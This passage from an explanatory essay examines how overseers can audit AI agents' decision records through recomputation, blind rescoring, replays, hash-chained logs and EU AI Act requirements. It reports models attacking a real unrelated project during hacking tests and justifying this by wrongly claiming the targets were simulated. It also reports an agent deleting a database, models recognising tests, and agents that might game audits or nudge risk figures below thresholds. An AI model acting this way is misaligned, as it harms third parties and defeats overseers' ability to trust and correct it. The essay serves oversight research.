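| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The most common grounds for sustaining a protest in 2025 were unreasonable technical evaluations, unreasonable cost or price evaluations, and unreasonable rejections of proposals. All three concern the judgments behind the scores, which nobody could check by re-adding the points.

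The 14% figure covers only protests that GAO ruled on, so it is not the share of all contracts that agencies get wrong. Losing bidders protest only when they see a chance of winning and the contract is worth the legal fees, so the protested awards are not a random sample. An agency that realises its file is weak often corrects the problem before GAO rules. This removes many of the clearest mistakes from the count and leaves largely the cases the agency thought it could defend.

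Voluntary corrections can't all be counted as errors either, because agencies don't report why they make them, and some may simply want to avoid a dispute. A sustained protest doesn't prove that the wrong company won, because a proper evaluation might have had the same result. Several losers can also protest the same award. The jump in 2023 came largely from the many protests over one very large purchase of information technology services. The number of filings also depends on how much the government buys. Covington attributes the 6% fall in 2025 to changes in procurement that significantly reduced the number of contracts.

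GAO closed 1,676 protests in 2025. If the effectiveness rate applies to all of them, about 870 protesters got some relief, but only 53 got it through a ruling. Most of the relief therefore came from agencies that reconsidered once they knew an outsider would read the file.

### What an agent's record would lack

Both records helped outsiders partly because of the institutions around them. An agent's score record would have few such institutions around it unless somebody set them up.

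In both cases the decision-makers had set the criteria beforehand. DOE issued its guidelines about 18 months before it recommended the three sites, so readers could see that costs were supposed to matter little and that variety in the rock was supposed to matter. ATP could show that the Air Force had changed its standard because the original was in writing. An agent that chooses its criteria and weights after seeing the plans can't be caught departing from them, because it can write criteria that fit the plan it prefers. Overseers can prevent this fairly easily by writing the criteria and prices once and using them for hundreds of repairs.

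Readers who want to find fault are harder to replace. ATP stood to win a $300 million contract, and people in three states might have had to live near the country's nuclear waste. Nobody loses anything when an agent rejects plan A, so nobody has a reason to spend a day looking for the mistake that led to the rejection. The overseer usually wants the database working again and may welcome a table that lets the repair start. The lack of motivated readers is probably the most serious gap, because the other conditions accomplish little if nobody uses them.

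Outsiders also had access to much of the evidence behind the scores. DOE published the ratings and a long environmental assessment of each site, and GAO can read the bids. An agent's table contains an estimate of 1% for plan C, but by default it doesn't include the backup tests or past repairs that might support the figure. A separate log may contain some of that evidence, if the agent looked at any. If the agent guessed, an auditor has no evidence to examine, and the record should make that obvious.

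Finally, someone had the power to reopen the decision. Congress could overrule the department, and GAO's recommendations usually have an effect even though federal agencies can refuse them. An AI agent's overseers have more authority than GAO because they can cancel any plan without the agent's agreement, but their power may last only until the plan starts. In the Air Force case, the decision became too costly to reverse within months. An AI agent can act much faster, and one deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Federal law deals with this problem by pausing work on a contract when a bidder protests promptly. An agent's plan has no such pause unless its developers build one, and without it a reviewer may find a mistake in the scoring table too late to prevent the damage.

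Agencies can't predict which awards will lead to a protest, so a sensible official writes every file as if a hostile lawyer might read it. This habit may improve far more decisions than GAO reviews. An AI agent won't become more careful in the same way just because its overseers audit a few records. Its instructions or training would have to make the audits affect its behavior, and that kind of training invites gaming.

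## How can an auditor check a score record?

An auditor can check a score record in six main ways. They range from a check that code can run in a fraction of a second to one that requires the results of several hundred finished jobs.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the totals | The record | Wrong sums, or a choice that contradicts the figures | Wrong estimates and weights |
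| Measure the margin | The record | Choices that a small change would reverse | Large errors in the estimates |
| Score the plans again | A second scorer | Errors particular to the agent | Errors that both scorers make |
| Compare weights | Records of similar decisions | Weights that shift to suit one decision | Weights that are wrong every time |
| Replay with one fact changed | A copy of the situation | Scores or choices that ignore a fact | Facts that the auditor doesn't change |
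| Compare estimates with results | Hundreds of finished jobs | Estimates that are wrong on average | Errors about rejected plans |

### Checking the table by itself

Code can recompute every number in the database record that is calculated from other numbers. It can confirm that plan B's 2% risk scores 75 on a scale where 5% scores 0 and 1% scores 100, that the totals are 50, 52.5 and 60, and that the agent chose the plan with the highest total. It should also confirm that each criterion has the same weight for every plan. These checks would have caught DecisionFlow's uneven weights and its choice of an option with the lower total.

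The code should look for dominated plans in the raw hours, percentages and dollars rather than in the scores, because the scores may be wrong. If the scores follow from those figures and every weight is above zero, a dominated plan can't have the highest total. So if an agent chose plan D, which matches plan B on time and cost but has a 10% risk instead of 2%, either a score is wrong or the agent disregarded the totals. The agent may have had a sensible reason, such as plan B needing a colleague who is on holiday, but then the record lacks the criterion that decided the choice.

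A record can pass all of these tests even if the agent made up the 1%.

The margin is how far a weight or an estimate has to move before another plan wins. Keep the weight for cost at 0.2 and call the weight for time t, which leaves 0.8 − t for data loss. Then

plan A's total = 100t + 20

plan C's total = 100(0.8 − t) + 10 = 90 − 100t

Raising the weight for time, t, from 0.30 to 0.35 makes plans A and C tie at 55, so the choice was close. Plan B then scores 51.25. In dollar terms, A and C tie when an hour is worth $43.75 and a point of risk $112.50, compared with $37.50 and $125 under the original weights.

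An auditor who changes only the weight for data loss and adjusts the other two in proportion would miss this, because plan C stays ahead even at 0.45. It's safer to move weight directly from one criterion to another and try every pair of criteria. The auditor can also remove each plan in turn to see whether the result depends on a plan that lost.

Estimates have margins too. At the overseers' prices, plan C would tie with plan B if the repair took 12 hours instead of 10, or if the risk were 1.6%. Changing one number at a time makes the result look more secure than it is, because smaller changes together, to a risk of 1.3% and a repair of 11 hours, would also produce a tie.

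A narrow margin between plans does little harm if the estimates are roughly right, because the plans are then about equally good. A wide margin can hide a more harmful mistake in the estimates. For example, an agent that mistakes a live storage volume for a disposable one will rate the risk of deleting it near zero, so deletion will score far above the other plans.

### Comparing with other scores and other records

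The auditor can test the estimates by having another person or model score the same plans. The second scorer should see the plans in a different order and should not see the agent's scores, totals or choice, much as the Energy Department's managers set their trade-offs without seeing the estimates for the sites. If the second scorer is a model, it should come from a different model family from the agent's and inspect the database itself.

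Suppose three blind scorers put plan C's risk at 1%, 1.5% and 2.5%, and agree with the agent about everything else. Their average of 1.67% raises plan C's cost at the overseers' prices from $700 to $783, so plan B now has the lowest cost, at $775. An overseer now knows that the choice depends on one disputed number, although the scorers have not shown that the agent was wrong.

An auditor can learn more from the pattern of disagreement than from its size. If the second scorer rates all three risks higher by the same amount, the agent may simply underestimate risk in general. If the second scorer disagrees only about the agent's chosen plan, and does so across many records, the agent may be scoring the plans it prefers too generously.

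With records of similar repairs, the auditor can also check whether the agent changes its priorities to suit the case. The auditor should compare prices, not weights. If the plans for the next repair take between 4 and 6 hours, the ranges of risk and cost stay the same, and the agent again writes weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the price of an hour has risen from $37.50 to $150.

Once the auditor has converted the weights to prices, unusual records stand out. Some will have good explanations, such as a repair on the last weekend before Christmas. Unusual prices are more suspicious if they nearly always change which plan wins. Suppose an agent departs from its normal prices in 30 of 300 repairs. If it has honest reasons, many of those departures should leave the choice unchanged. If 28 of the 30 change it, the agent is probably picking prices to fit a plan it already prefers.

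An agent that undervalues the data in every repair would pass this test. The auditor could catch this by comparing the value the agent assigns to the data with the value the overseers assign, or with the value inferred from the agent's choices.

### Replaying the decision

In a replay, the auditor puts the agent back in the situation it was in before the choice, changes one fact and has it fill in the table again. For the database, the auditor might change a line in the notes so that last night's backup turns out to be damaged. If this ought to raise plan C's risk from 1% to 3%, and plan B doesn't rely on the backup, plan B should now win. There are four possible results:

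| Plan C's stated risk | The agent's choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Plan B | The fact affects both the scores and the choice |
| Rises | Still plan C | The choice doesn't follow the scores |
| Stays at 1% | Plan B | The fact affects the choice, but the table leaves it out |
| Stays at 1% | Still plan C | The agent missed the fact or ignored it |

If code makes the choice, the outcomes in the two middle rows can't occur, and the auditor only has to check whether the estimate responds to the change. The change must also be big enough to alter which plan ranks first. A rise from 1% to 1.2% should leave plan C ranked first.

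A real incident closely parallels the second row. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). In October the institute published the results of replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, added more and more evidence that its target was a real, unrelated person, and then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

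The added evidence did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 changes to the summary, the model attacked in every replay. But when the researchers asked it about the situation in separate conversations, about four changes were enough for it to describe an attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they described attacking as harmful to real people.

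An auditor who had only questioned the model would have wrongly predicted what it would do. Filling in a risk table may be more like answering a question than carrying out a long task. If so, an agent could record a high risk for a plan and carry it out anyway, unless code enforces the result.

The model's written reasons were also unreliable. It often claimed, on weak evidence, that its targets were simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human developers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept such reasoning and let the action pass. A note in a score record that the database is "only a test copy" could have the same effect, so the auditor should check whether that is true before looking at any score that depends on it.

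Replays are useful only if the agent behaves as it would in real work. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test. As models get better at recognising tests, a replay that finds no problems will become weaker evidence.

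### What a replay can prove about a failure

After a failure, an investigator can use a replay to test an explanation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this idea in October 2026. Small agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. When an agent failed, another model read the whole run, picked one step and proposed a different action for it. Software restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. The score is

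causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

with five attempts for each. The second term matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help. When the researchers replayed a random step with nothing changed, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. An auditor of score records needs the same control. If the damaged backup makes the agent choose plan B in four replays out of five, but it also chooses plan B in one out of five when nothing has changed, the fact accounts for 60 percentage points of the shift, not 80.

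In one failure, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email or none at all. Seven of the 13 models proposed a better email, which raised the agent's success rate from one in five attempts to five in five, an improvement of 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. This diagnosis was plausible, but it lowered the success rate from three in five to zero, a drop of 60 percentage points.

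The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points for repair across 62 failures. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were never repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step had gone wrong, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth for repairs. Several second scorers can likewise agree on an estimate and all be wrong.

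Finding a mistake afterwards is also a different task from stopping it in time. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch the same runs live, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score was 45.2 points when it knew that the run had failed, but 30.6 when it watched live. Three other models showed no clear difference. A model that is good at explaining how a database was lost may therefore be a poor choice to approve repairs, so overseers should test it on both tasks.

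Replays were easy in the simulated shop because each tool gave the same reply whenever the shop was in the same state. A live system can't be fully replayed, because nobody can restore both the database and the customers who were using it. An auditor can still have the agent write the table again from saved tool replies, if someone kept those replies, the agent's instructions and a snapshot of the data.

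### Comparing estimates with results

Every repair produces an actual time and cost to compare with the agent's estimates. If plan C-style repairs take 13 hours on average and the agent keeps writing 10, a few dozen records should be enough to show the error. Data losses are so rare that the auditor needs far more records to check their estimated risk. Suppose the agent estimates a 1% risk of data loss for each of 300 repairs, so about three losses are expected, and the auditor raises an alarm at seven. If the estimates are right, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the true risk is 5%, the auditor will almost certainly notice. But if it is 2%, double the estimate, the chance of an alarm is only about 39%.

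A moderate excess of losses doesn't prove that the agent understates risks on purpose. Suppose two plans each have a true risk of 2%, and the agent is equally likely to estimate each at 1% or 3%. Its estimates are right on average, but if it picks the plan with the lower estimate, the chosen plan's recorded risk will be 1% three times out of four, for an average of 1.5%. With three plans, the average falls to 1.25%. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It can also make an honest agent look biased towards its preferred plans when a second scorer checks the chosen plans.

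Rejected plans have no results, but overseers could collect some by having code occasionally run the second-best plan when the top two scores are close and no veto applies. At the overseers' prices, plan B costs only $75 more than plan C, so doing this in one out of ten close repairs would cost an average of $7.50 per close repair. The results would also show whether the agent exaggerates the risks of plans it doesn't want.

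### Does the plan steer the action?

A record could pass all six checks even if the agent ignores it after starting work. Deleting the plan to see whether the agent behaves differently can be misleading. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, studied agents that had two useful pieces of information to look up, in either order. Each pair of plans differed only in which piece came first. For a choice of hotel, for example, one plan gave priority to ratings and the other to prices.

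The main experiment, published in September 2026, covered 3,200 decision windows, each of which usually ended with the agent's first relevant lookup. Switching the plan's stated priority changed the agents' choices by 60 to 99 percentage points. In the online shopping tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the first item in 90.9% of windows when the plan gave it priority, 84.9% when there was no plan, and 0.3% when the plan gave priority to the other item. Deleting the plan that gave the first item priority changed the result by only six points, while switching the priority changed it by 91. The model usually looked up the first item even without a plan, so deleting that plan couldn't show how closely the model followed plans.

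Without a plan, the item an agent started with also depended on the arbitrary order of the customer's orders or reservations. When the researchers reversed the list, the share of agents that started with a given item fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. With a plan, the order made almost no difference. A written plan can therefore make an agent's behaviour more predictable, even if the agent would often have done the same thing without it.

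The plans did not clearly help the agents finish their tasks. In 1,080 complete runs, the change in success compared with no plan ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points, and every interval for the shopping and airline tasks included or touched zero. This isn't very surprising, because both lookups were useful and the plans mainly determined which came first. A single sentence stating the priority was also enough to steer the agents strongly in those tasks, so steering alone doesn't justify a long plan.

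In the database case, the auditor should swap the plan instead of deleting it. On a test copy of the database, the auditor would give the agent a record that names plan B as the winner and see whether it carries out plan B. Even this test covers only the start of the work. Li and colleagues kept their plans in context throughout, but an agent in its ninth hour of work on plan C may no longer have the record in context.

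### Tying the record to events

An auditor comparing a record with what happened has to know that the agent wrote it before acting and that nobody has changed it since. *Auditable Agents* ranks log protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before it with a digital fingerprint, so changing plan C's risk from 3% to 1% after the repair would break the later links. A signed log also lets outsiders verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

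An agent that could rewrite the whole chain could also recalculate the fingerprints. The log therefore has to be on a system the agent can't edit, and the agent must not have access to the signing key.

Software can check and record an agent's tool calls with little delay. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis keeps a signed, hash-chained record of every call. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, the research group that published these results also developed Aegis, and it has not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system.

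The record also needs the fields required to check the overseers' rules. Suppose the overseers require a person to approve any plan with a stated risk above 3% before it runs. To check this, an auditor needs the stated risk, the approval and a link between the plan and the commands the agent ran. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't decide whether the agent followed the rule. *Auditable Agents* treats "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside compliance and violation.

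The log should also include earlier attempts. If software rejects a plan for its stated risk of 3.1% and the agent resubmits it at 2.9%, the final record looks normal. With both versions, the auditor can check whether the agent learned anything in between. If it ran no test and read no new file, it had no reason to change the number.

An auditor can check a score record more easily if every estimate links to the tool calls behind it. Plan C's 1% estimate could link to the command that tested last night's backup, and every repair command could include the record's number. The auditor could then see whether the test ran and whether the agent followed plan C.

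Without such links, a monitor has to search for the evidence, and current models are not very good at this. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues tested eight models on logs of real programming sessions in which the user objected to an earlier decision, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026). The models saw the log up to the objection and had to find the decision and the evidence for it. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. For the three models that the researchers also compared by log length, the average fell from 67% with the shortest logs to 42% with the longest.

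The researchers then used code to group each log's entries, linking a user's request to the agent's actions and replies, with references to the original entries. The hit rate rose for all eight models, to between 37% and 61%, but even the best models still missed all the correct evidence in about four sessions out of ten. In a related test, the models had to find places where a program no longer did what its documentation said, although its existing tests still passed. The same kind of grouping helped every model locate the changed code. But better evidence didn't always lead to a better understanding of the decision.

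A linked result can also prove less than it seems to. In one of the case studies, an agent's check of an outside service passed because it reused a stored response and never contacted the service. A backup test could similarly pass without testing anything. The auditor has to open the linked result and see what the command did.

Signatures and links can prove that the agent wrote 1% before the repair began and show what it had looked at by then, but they can't prove that the 1% is correct.

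### What European law requires

The EU's rules on logs and oversight for AI don't apply yet. Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, a high-risk system must log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but the list doesn't include the reasons for a decision.

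The European Commission's text of *Article 14* comes closer to requiring reasons. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its human overseers understand its abilities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A score record could help overseers interpret an agent's choice, but the article doesn't require the agent to list rejected plans, state its weights or explain each decision.

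Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU postponed these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

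Lawyers and researchers may interpret the duties as requiring more than the text states. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight. On that view, a log should at least show who approved plan C. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a provider could warn overseers about automation bias in the manual but still show them a neat column of totals that encourages it.

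An agent that repairs an ordinary car rental company's database probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so even after 2027 its overseers would have to decide for themselves what it must record.
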